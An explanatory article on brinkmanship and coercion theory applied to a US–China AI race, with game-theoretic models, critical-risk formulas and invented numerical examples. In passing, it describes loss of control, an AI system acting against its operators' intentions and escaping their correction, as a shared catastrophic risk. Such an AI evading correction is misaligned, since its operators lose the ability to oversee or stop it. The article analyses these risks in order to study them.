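# AI brinkmanship between great powers: coercion under a shared risk of disaster

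## What is brinkmanship, and what would it look like with AI?

Brinkmanship means coercing a rival by deliberately raising the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides, until one of them gives way. The American politician Adlai Stevenson probably coined the word in 1956 to mock Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had said that getting to the verge of war without going over it was a necessary art. Most of the theory grew out of the nuclear confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose best-known episode is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Governments racing to build very powerful artificial intelligence could use the same tactic. One government might race in a way that endangers everyone, including its own population, and offer to slow down in exchange for a concession from its rival.

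### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

Coercion means changing another state's behaviour by threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling divided it into deterrence, which stops a rival from acting, and compellence, his own word for threats that make a rival act or give something up. He illustrated the difference with two cars. To deter, a driver can park across a road and wait, leaving any oncoming driver to decide whether to crash. Compelling a parked driver to move is harder, because the oncoming driver must be going too fast to stop in time, so that only the parked driver can prevent a collision.

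Unlike deterrence, compellence needs a deadline, which must give the target enough time to comply but not so much that it has no need to. The coercer must also make clear where the demand stops, such as how far the target has to withdraw. And the target has to believe that compliance will end the danger. As Schelling noted, it is hard for a coercer to show in advance that it will not demand a second mile once the target has withdrawn the first. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* conclude that threats suit deterrence and promises suit compellence. To end North Korea's nuclear programme, for example, an outside power could threaten to cut off aid or promise to invest in the country once the programme is gone.

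With AI, a demand not to start a crash programme would be deterrent, while demands to close an existing programme or lift export controls on advanced chips would be compellent. The United States and China both already develop advanced AI, so most demands to slow down would ask a government to stop something it is doing, which makes them compellent and therefore harder to achieve.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

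Nuclear weapons created a puzzle for coercion of either type. If carrying out a threat would destroy the state that made it, the target has good reason to think that the state will hold back. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) illustrates the puzzle with two people in a rowing boat. One tells the other to row, or he will tip the boat over and drown them both. The other doesn't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over, the other has a reason to row, because they could now drown without either of them choosing to.

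Although a state cannot credibly threaten suicide, it can credibly start a process that may end in disaster regardless of what it later wants. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and he imagined its purest form as a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The owner shows the rival that the wheel will spin once a day until the rival meets the owner's demands, and that each spin has a known probability of setting off total war without the owner ever deciding on it.

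A compellent threat has to carry low odds of disaster, because both sides face the risk from the first day and for as long as the target takes to decide. A deterrent threat can be as large as one likes, since nothing happens if it works. One of Schelling's examples of compellence was a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week of refusal. At that rate, the probability that disaster has struck after *n* weeks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. The coercer faces the same risk, so it needs a rival that can comply quickly.

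Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that its creator does not completely control. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, rather than a cliff edge where a person can stand firmly, look down and decide whether to jump. The footing is irregular, neither the climber nor the onlookers know quite how great the danger of slipping is, and the climber is roped to his adversary. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) pointed out that Schelling was trying to define more clearly what he saw governments already doing, and that manipulating risk could serve deterrence as well as compellence.

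Chance can come from false alarms, mechanical failure, panic or misread intentions. It can also come from the ordinary workings of a government, where a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) counts self-control among the sources of risk alongside accidents, which places part of the unpredictability in the leaders making the threats.

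Talk alone does not create such a risk. In Schelling's example, nobody can announce that he was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today; he has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. Being vague about intentions does not work either. If a state says that it may or may not retaliate, as it pleases, its rival will guess that it will prefer not to when the time comes. The doubt has to be about events that the state does not fully control. A safe outcome proves little about how dangerous the move was, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not prove that the game is harmless.

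Brinkmanship has a weakness, which Schelling conceded in a footnote. If the coercer can still stop the process, the rival may hold firm and wait for the coercer to lose its nerve. An AI project that its owner can pause at any time has this weakness.

### What an AI race is a race for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them, but definitions vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set the bar for AGI at the level of the most competent humans and suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, Mazarr sets a much lower bar of AI that performs thousands of functions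 as well as humans do and some of them dramatically better. These differences help explain why a few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived while others think it is years or decades away.

Researchers also disagree about how quickly superintelligence would follow. In an "intelligence explosion", the fast scenario, AI systems improve the research that produces the next AI systems, and each round makes the next one faster. Sceptics of rapid change reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they transform an economy.

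Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. How likely this is is disputed. Rendall and colleagues treat it as the new danger in an AI race, since earlier arms races already carried the risks of being overtaken and of triggering a war. It also best fits the logic of the rocking boat, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers would threaten them along with everyone else.

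In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Whether AI could give a great power such a lead is perhaps the most contested point, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats it as a premise that needs its own argument. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making a leak-proof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would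 fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. Governments can act on any of these beliefs even if they are wrong, and one that mistakenly fears a disarming strike may still be quick to use force.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Game theorists describe the choice between racing and restraint with three two-player games, in which each player either races or restrains itself. They customarily label the four possible outcomes for a player T (it races while its rival restrains itself), R (both restrain themselves), P (both race) and S (it restrains itself while its rival races). The games differ only in how the players rank these outcomes.

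- **Prisoner's dilemma:** T > R > P > S. Racing pays whatever the rival does, so both race, although both would have preferred joint restraint.
- **Stag hunt:** R > T > P > S. Joint restraint is the best outcome for each player, but a player that doubts its rival's restraint does better to race.
- **Chicken:** T > R > S > P. Each player would most like to race alone, but yielding to a rival who races beats a collision.

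Schelling studied surprise attack, a problem with the structure of a stag hunt. A man takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content if the burglar left, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to shoot for the same reason. This is preemption, acting first because one expects acting second to be worse. It differs from brinkmanship because it can produce a catastrophe between two parties who want nothing from each other.

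Brinkmanship resembles the game of chicken. The matrix below ranks each state's outcomes in that game from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is State A's rank.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither state randomizes, chicken has two stable outcomes, and in each one state races while the other yields. Each wants to be the one that races, so each gains by convincing the other that it will not yield. Bertrand Russell compared Dulles's policy to this game for that reason. But the game's payoff matrix treats disaster as certain once both refuse to yield, whereas in brinkmanship the probability of disaster rises for as long as both hold out, and either can still back down.

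The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in the order of S (the payoff from yielding alone) and P (the payoff when neither side yields). A government that thinks losing an AI race would be worse than a joint race, with all its dangers, has no reason to yield. To win concessions from it, a rival must make the joint race look worse to it than losing, which also worsens the rival's own prospects.

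Modellers have not settled on one game for AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation yields the highest growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Later versions add destabilizing "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike, which make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), the game depends on the gap in capability between the two states and the size of the catastrophic risk. Racing is the only stable outcome for one range of these values. Outside that range, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other would exploit its pause.

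### The AI version, step by step

An attempt at brinkmanship with AI would run roughly as follows.

1. A state speeds up its most advanced AI work or cuts the safety work that goes with it. It might shorten testing, for instance, or hand more of the research to AI systems under less supervision.
2. The probability of a disaster for everyone rises, and the rival can tell that it has risen.
3. The state attaches a demand. It will return to a slower pace if the rival accepts a limit on its own AI project, say, or lifts its export controls.
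4. The rival concedes, matches the speed, or attacks the project by sabotage or force.

With AI, the technology takes the place of the roulette wheel. If developers cannot be sure how a hurriedly built system will behave, disaster could happen without anyone choosing it. The analogy is weak in other respects. The wheel's odds are known, but nobody can give an agreed probability of losing control of an AI system, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Even a real danger puts no pressure on a rival that fails to recognize it. The black box also stops when the rival complies, whereas slowing an AI project down would not undo what it had already built.

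The rival's choice in the fourth step is harder to predict than in the rowing boat, because an accelerating AI project makes the rival fear both a shared disaster, which is a reason to concede, and being overtaken, which is a reason to speed up. If it matches the speed, the risk rises again and the demand remains unmet. If it attacks, it trades some of the risk of an AI disaster for a risk of war.

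### A dangerous race, a race with a demand, and dominance

An AI race can be reckless without being brinkmanship, which requires deliberately creating risk. In a merely dangerous race, both sides hurry because each is afraid of falling behind, and the danger is a by-product that neither wants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the Cold War arms build-up this way: neither superpower wanted the situation, but each saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival, and competitive pressure made both more willing to risk extinction. Neither side in such a race can end it by conceding, because neither has asked for anything. The danger may still influence a rival. Schelling observed that precautions a state takes for other reasons may create a threat of inadvertent war without anyone realizing it, and an AI race could make a rival more cautious in the same way.

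Brinkmanship starts when a state uses a shared risk of disaster to back a demand. The state may never say so openly, since governments do not like to admit that they are not fully in control of events, and this makes brinkmanship hard to recognize from outside. A state is practicing it if it raised the risk to get something and would lower the risk once it had it. Proposing that both sides slow down is not brinkmanship by itself, even if the state making the proposal is racing hard. It becomes brinkmanship if the state sped up to force the other side to accept.

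A state whose AI already gave it a decisive strategic advantage could coerce a rival without brinkmanship. It could threaten to disable the rival's armed forces or economy, and it could carry out the threat deliberately and survive, because the harm would fall on the rival. But it would have no way to reassure the rival, which would have little protection against a second demand after the first. Governments still racing for that advantage will therefore be slow to concede if they expect a concession to let their rival dominate them later.

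## How can a risk that threatens both sides win concessions?

A risk that threatens both sides can win concessions because one side may have more reason to bear it than the other. The political scientist Robert Powell made this argument in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) to explain why two states' abilities to destroy each other don't simply cancel out. A state with more to gain by winning, or more to lose by giving in, will bear more risk. If its rival knows this, the rival does better to concede at once than after both have spent some time in danger.

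### Taking turns to raise the risk

In two early papers, *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) and *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), Powell modelled a crisis as bargaining in which the states move in turn. ("MAD" stands for mutually assured destruction, the condition in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.) Such a crisis runs roughly like this:

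1. The challenger either accepts the status quo or demands a change and creates some risk of disaster.
2. If disaster does not strike, the defender either concedes or stands firm, which raises the risk further.
3. The challenger either backs down or raises the risk again.
4. The turns continue until one side quits or the crisis gets out of control.

Each state knows its own resolve, or how much risk it will bear rather than give way, but has to guess the other's. Powell (2009; first published in 1990), in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, called such crises contests of resolve. Other things being equal, the less resolved side quits first.

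The 2003 article simplifies the contest further. The risk grows with time, and each state only has to decide when to quit. Suppose State A would quit once the total risk reached 3 per cent and State B once it reached 5 per cent. Then A quits at 3 per cent and B wins, unless disaster has struck by then. Both have run the same 3 per cent risk, but only B gains anything. Powell compared this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins the prize but every bidder pays the second-highest bid, with risk taking the place of money.

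A bidder that knows it will lose should stay out of the auction, because the loser also pays its bid. Powell concluded that there is no crisis if both states know which of them is more resolute, even if neither knows exactly how resolute the other is. The less resolute state gives way at the outset or never makes a challenge. A crisis breaks out only if each state thinks it may well be the more resolute one.

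Powell argued that brinkmanship does not require boldness, in reply to some scholars who had cited the caution of real leaders as evidence against brinkmanship theory. Leaders can fear each further step and still take it because they fear backing down more.

### The critical risk

The critical risk is the highest probability of disaster at which a state still prefers holding out to conceding. To derive it, suppose a state knows that its rival will give way, provided that it first holds out through a probability *p* of disaster. Let *H* be the value of holding out successfully, *C* the value of conceding and *D* the value of disaster. Holding out brings *H* with probability 1 − *p* and *D* with probability *p*, so the state should hold out if

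(1 − *p*)*H* + *pD* ≥ *C*

Rearranging gives

*p* ≤ (*H* − *C*) / (*H* − *D*)

The right-hand side is the critical risk. Its numerator is how much worse conceding is than winning, and its denominator is how much worse disaster is than winning. Powell wrote the same formula as R = (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the payoff from prevailing, s is the loss from submitting and d is the loss from disaster.

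In an invented example, the challenger has sped up its AI work and demands that the defender accept limits on its own AI project. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Holds out and the rival gives way | 0 (keeps the status quo) | +10 (wins the limits) |
| Gives way | −10 (accepts the limits) | −2 (backs down) |
| Disaster | −100 | −100 |
| Critical risk | 10/100 = 10% | 12/110 ≈ 10.9% |

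At a 10 per cent risk, holding out is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10 to the defender, the same as accepting the limits. The challenger tolerates slightly more risk, because winning is 12 points better for it than backing down. If both governments knew these numbers, the defender would concede before the race became dangerous, and a difference of less than one percentage point in the risk they would tolerate would have settled the dispute. But no government could measure its rival's preferences that precisely. With values this close, each could reasonably believe itself the more resolute, which is when Powell expected crises.

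The challenger can improve its position by asking for less. Suppose it halves the demand, so that the limits would cost the defender 5 points and bring the challenger 5. The defender's critical risk falls to 5 per cent (5/100) and the challenger's to about 6.7 per cent (7/105). Both sides now have less at stake, but the gap between their critical risks has widened in the challenger's favour because backing down would still cost the challenger 2 points.

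Protection against the disaster also changes how much risk a state will accept. Powell built his 2003 model to study American missile defence, and he reasoned that a state with less to fear from a nuclear attack would press its interests harder in a crisis. He concluded that unless the defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States. In the invented case, if the challenger halved its own loss in a disaster, to −50, its critical risk would rise to 20 per cent.

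Powell thought brinkmanship could describe disputes outside the Cold War if both states regard some outcome as worse than giving in and can create a chance of that outcome without deliberately choosing it. If a government considers conceding as bad as disaster, *C* equals *D*, the critical risk is 100 per cent, and no danger will make the government concede. Whether governments see an AI race that way is disputed.

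### How small risks add up

The critical risk applies to the whole crisis, but states face the danger a little at a time. Suppose each round of refusal in the invented case carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. Like Schelling's 1 per cent a week, this compounds. It reaches 9.6 per cent over five rounds, which either side would accept in return for certain victory, and 11.4 per cent over six, which neither would accept. If both had known at the start that winning would take six rounds, the defender would have preferred to concede and the challenger to drop its demand.

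But nobody tells them this in advance, and by the sixth round the risk of the first five is sunk. Both states have survived it, and conceding now would not undo it. Only the next 2 per cent counts. Suppose the defender plans to hold out for one more round and believes that the challenger will then back down with probability *q*. If the challenger does not, the defender will concede. The extra round is worth

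0.98 × [*q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × (−10)] + 0.02 × (−100)

This is better than conceding immediately, which is worth −10, if *q* is more than about 18 per cent. The same calculation for the challenger gives about 17 per cent. Each state will continue as long as it sees nearly a one-in-five chance that the other is about to concede. Both can believe this in the first round and still believe it in the sixth. Decisions that each look reasonable can therefore add up to a total risk that neither state would have accepted at the start.

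Learning should stop them. Every time a rival refuses to quit, it gives evidence of its resolve, so *q* should fall until one side decides that the other is too unlikely to quit. States in Powell's model therefore usually run much less risk than their resolve would allow. In one of his examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. Running more risk would improve its chance of winning, but not by enough to justify the added danger. Powell meant these numbers to be suggestive, and they do not estimate the danger of any real crisis.

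Powell also cited Barry Nalebuff's 1986 finding that the total risk does not depend on how quickly the danger grows. If it grows faster, the states quit sooner, because they care about risk and not about time. This holds only if the states can see the risk rising and stop at any level they choose, which an AI race might not allow. If a single step, such as putting a poorly understood system in charge of further AI research, carried a 15 per cent risk of disaster, neither state in the invented case could take it and stay within its critical risk.

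### Why hidden resolve rewards bluffing

How hard a state presses in Powell's auction depends on its reputation as well as its resolve. It presses harder if its rival thinks it is tough, and less hard if its rival seems tough. So a reputation for toughness helps a state whether or not the state deserves it. A government that would quit at a 1 per cent risk of disaster has good reason to announce that it will never accept limits on its AI programme. One that would hold out to 20 per cent would announce the same thing, so the rival learns little from the announcement. Holding out is better evidence of resolve because it is dangerous, but a bluffer can also hold out for a few rounds.

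Bluffing is part of a more general explanation of war. Because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. As Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) recount, James Fearon showed in 1995 that rational states may still fight if they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. In brinkmanship, the less resolute state could spare both sides the risk by conceding at the start, but neither can reliably tell which of them is less resolute. Disaster can then strike even when both states have reasoned correctly, because each sensibly bet that the other would quit and the crisis got out of control before either did.

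Powell calculated that the danger is greatest when it is unclear which state is more resolute. If one state is almost certain that its rival is weak-willed, the risk is low. The risk rises as the rival seems tougher and the outcome becomes harder to predict, then falls once the rival seems almost certain to be the more resolute side.

In a 1988 paper, Powell found that the state with the greatest resolve may lose a crisis, that greater resolve can reduce a state's chances of prevailing, and that reducing misperception may destabilize a crisis. His later auction model suggests how some of this could happen. A resolute state may quit early because its rival has a fearsome but undeserved reputation. If good intelligence exposes that reputation as false, a contest that looked settled becomes open, and both states may now think it worth holding out. Powell also concluded in the 1988 paper that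 crises are less likely when the states' interests conflict severely than when they conflict mildly.

More recent work is more pessimistic about brinkmanship. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models repeated bargaining between a side that makes proposals and a side that can veto them. In the model, only proposers that are more willing to take risks engage in brinkmanship, and it is likely to fail.

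### When pressing harder is also more dangerous

Military strength plays almost no part in the standard models of brinkmanship. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) acknowledged that this was largely an assumption, and that decision-makers in some crises had faced a trade-off between power and risk. According to *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), the Saltzman Institute's announcement of a lecture by Powell, a state that uses more force is more likely to prevail if events stay under control, but it also makes losing control more likely.

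With this trade-off in the model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. Powell also derived a version of the stability-instability paradox. If each increase in force adds a lot of risk, very violent conflicts become less likely, but less violent ones become more likely.

Two 2025 papers by other researchers continue this line of work. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models two states that fight a conventional war over an asset and may stumble into a nuclear exchange. *Threading the Needle* looks for ways to ease the trade-off and concludes that a challenger needs a conventional military option that can succeed without more escalation than the challenger wants.

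In an AI race, speed would be the equivalent of military power. Faster development improves a state's chance of winning if disaster is avoided, but it also makes disaster more likely. If Powell's results carried over, a government would speed up only moderately when its rival was probably more resolute. All-out races would also become rarer, and smaller provocations more common, if haste were known to be very dangerous. Nobody has tested either prediction, and Powell's models concern wars over territory or influence, where force, unlike AI development, does not also build something valuable.

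### What "chance" consists of

Pauly and McDermott object that theorists of brinkmanship have left out the people who make the decisions. They criticize Powell for modelling only "autonomous" risk, which grows simply because a crisis continues, whereas real leaders do things that create risk. Powell had admitted that the states in his simplest model cannot change how fast the risk grows. Pauly and McDermott's deeper objection is that an accident, even an accidental nuclear explosion, does not start a nuclear war unless some leader decides to fire back. If leaders are too rational to do that, then nothing has been left to chance and the threat is empty. Powell had made a similar argument in 1985.

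Pauly and McDermott's solution is to look for chance in the leaders as well as in accidents. Leaders can fail to control themselves or others. They can also make accidents more likely by putting forces on alert or sending them close to the enemy, but they still have to decide what to do after an accident happens. Pauly and McDermott would therefore replace Schelling's smooth slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips will probably land on a ledge, where she can choose to climb back up or jump further down.

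Self-control fails when a leader panics, flies into a rage or acts on a false alarm. Control of others fails when a commander in charge of nuclear weapons uses them without orders. It also fails in a limited war when one side crosses a line it did not know about and leaves the decision to escalate to its enemy. President Kennedy accepted this kind of risk during the Berlin crisis of 1961. He wrote to NATO's supreme commander that the Soviets would not believe in the nuclear deterrent unless they saw that the alliance was ready to fight at a lower level of violence. In the same instructions, he acknowledged that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of any nuclear use.

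These failures give a leader leverage because the other side cannot rule them out. If a leader might retaliate out of anger or humiliation, even though it would be suicidal, the rival has reason to be afraid, so the leader does not need to hand the decision to a machine. Diplomats sometimes exploit this fear. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned the Soviet Union not to send troops to the Middle East. The Soviet ambassador replied that his superiors had become so angry that they wanted to send troops.

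Emotions also change how much risk a leader will accept. Pauly and McDermott cite psychological research in which anger made people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear made them more pessimistic and cautious. In the invented AI case, suppose the defender's leader finds the demand so humiliating that accepting limits feels like −20 instead of −10. The defender's critical risk then doubles to 20 per cent, and the challenger loses its advantage. A threat that provokes anger instead of the intended fear can therefore make its target harder to coerce.

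Leaders may misjudge the risk itself. They tend to overestimate their control over events. They also tend to see an adversary as more unified than it is, so they may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. If a leader thinks each round carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster when it really carries 2 per cent, the leader will put the total risk over ten rounds at 9.6 per cent instead of 18.3 per cent.

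Pauly and McDermott support their theory with general findings from psychology and historical illustrations, but do not test it systematically. They also limit it to crises between states that could both retaliate after a nuclear attack, and caution that it may not apply elsewhere. Their argument fits an AI race less well because loss of control, like a spin of Schelling's roulette wheel, would not require a leader's decision. Leaders' emotions would still affect how long they kept racing.

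Feigning a loss of self-control is difficult, as President Richard Nixon discovered. In 1969 he wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. He ordered 18 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons to fly towards Soviet airspace and turn away at the last minute. The strategy failed, and the North Vietnamese took him for a calculating man pretending to be mad. A North Vietnamese official, Nguyen Co Thach, later explained that his government could see American troops withdrawing step by step, which left Nixon with less force to back his threats.

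A leader who convinces the target that he really is mad might not win concessions, because the target can't rely on a madman to stop once it complies. To win concessions, a leader must seem likely to lose control if the target refuses and certain to keep control if it gives in.

Pauly and McDermott describe a general who made such a threat but could not keep the promise of safety that went with it. In 1757 a French army under Louis-Joseph de Montcalm besieged Fort William Henry, a British post in North America. Montcalm warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire, he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. The allies had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only reward, and they felt the surrender terms had cheated them of it. As the British marched out, some of the warriors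 attacked the column and caused dozens of casualties. The lack of control that had made Montcalm's threat believable also kept him from protecting the British after they surrendered.

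## When does an AI race give either side something to bargain with?

The critical-risk formula compares holding out with conceding and assumes that conceding ends the danger, which may not be true in an AI race. If one state stops and the other continues, the state that stopped can still suffer a disaster caused by its rival's AI, and it may also lose the race. Threatening to keep racing therefore gives a state bargaining power only if its rival would be better off giving way, which depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken. In most recent models, the race is one of the first two. Modeling it as chicken requires the extra assumption that two racers are much more dangerous than one.

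### The risk at which the game changes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, contains one of the simplest models of the race. It responds to two arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good, so any arms control agreement would be very unstable. Hunter Ash argued that, unlike with nuclear weapons, making AGI and "firing" it are the same action. In his view, a state that holds back has no way to retaliate, so holding back makes sense only if the probability of disaster is "well north of 50%".

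In the model, each of two states either races or restrains itself. The author makes these assumptions:

- Winning the race is worth *W* to the winner and −*W* to the loser.
- If both states race, each has an even chance of winning.
- The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which costs each state *D*.
- The first superintelligence defeats or prevents any later one, so only the winner's AI matters.
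- If neither state races, nothing changes and both get zero.

The payoffs, with the same labels as before, are:

- T (racing alone) = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*
- R (both restrain themselves) = 0
- P (both race) = −*qD*
- S (restraint while the rival races) = −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

In P, the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves only the risk of disaster. P is larger than S by (1 − *q*)*W*, so a state whose rival is racing always does better to race too. If its rival is holding back, racing pays only if T is greater than zero:

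(1 − *q*)*W* > *qD*, which rearranges to *q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that probability and a stag hunt above it. The switch comes at 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if disaster is 99 times as bad. It comes at 50 per cent, Ash's figure, only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. The author considers nine to one conservative, because losing control could mean extinction.

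The harm from losing the race does not affect the switch, because a state cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. Fear of losing is a reason to race only if the rival might not really stop. The value of winning does matter. If the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing, both states prefer a joint race to joint restraint when the risk is very low, so neither has any reason to offer anything in return for a slowdown. Companies may face a similar switch. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

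In a stag hunt, joint restraint is stable but not guaranteed. If *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and the risk is 15 per cent, racing alone is worth −0.5, joint restraint 0, a joint race −1.35 and restraint alone −2.2. With these invented numbers, a state should hold back only if it is at least 63 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. If the risk were 30 per cent, 26 per cent confidence would be enough. States therefore need less trust to stop a more dangerous race, provided that both governments recognize the danger.

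Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already described the race as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reasoned that the United States might race if it believed that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argued that the same beliefs imply that a race would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control and would undermine liberal democracy.

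### Three models with more moving parts

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches the same two games from different assumptions. In its model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, a benefit from adopting the technology later. A country at the baseline pace has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* when AGI arrives, to account for risks such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

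If one country accelerates while its rival does not, its chance of being first rises from one half to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than the shared cost *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same ranking of outcomes as a stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and a coordination game when *c* is 3.

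Unlike the LessWrong author, Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race with many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *G*

where *G* is how much more a country earns per round if both keep to the baseline than if it alone accelerates. In the example with a shared cost of 1, *G* must exceed 0.11 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 50 per cent, *G* must exceed 1, nine times as much. Benefits such as trade and investment could therefore support restraint while AGI seems distant, then cease to be enough as it gets closer.

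Countries can also punish each other for accelerating. Under one strategy in the report, both keep to the baseline until either accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This makes a promise to hold back more believable, because a country that breaks it loses the future gains from cooperation. But the strategy works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration. If the race has a known last round, the threat of punishment fails in that round, because there is no later round in which to punish, and then fails in each earlier round in turn.

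Repetition does not help in every model. In Root's model of the United States and China, it strengthens the incentives to compete. But risks also accumulate, including misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, and Root thinks these could lead the two states to cooperate on nonproliferation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* adds states of unequal strength. Each state either races or pauses to maximize safety, and a state that pauses may still win by developing superintelligence first. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in capability and on how uncertain the technology is. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state does. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes.

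The states are in one of four "worlds", depending on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, they face a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally strong states with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that the outcome switches from Preemption to Trust when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Safe Harmony begins at about 8.9 times. If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners brings less of an advantage.

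The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on surveys of experts, which the paper acknowledges involve considerable uncertainty. In one dataset, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of very bad outcomes. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The paper also concludes that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people commonly assume. Its evidence of open letters, opinion polls, summits and new AI safety institutes shows growing concern about AI, but doesn't establish that governments now fear disaster more than losing the race.

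### What would turn the race into chicken

Researchers often model racing and brinkmanship as different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models choose in such games, maps capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and brinkmanship to chicken. A race works like chicken only if a state would rather yield while the other races (payoff S) than have both race (payoff P).

A race never gives either side something to bargain with in the LessWrong model, because the risk *q* is the same whether one state races or both do. A state that yields gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The same is true of the RAND model, because the cost *c* does not grow when a second country accelerates. Abraham and colleagues found that a game of chicken could arise in their model only if two conditions both held. The slower country had to be more likely to win, and either coming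 second had to be better than coming first or the cost of acceleration had to be negative. They called these conditions generally unrealistic, but the changes they listed that would alter the game include a risk that grows when a second country accelerates.

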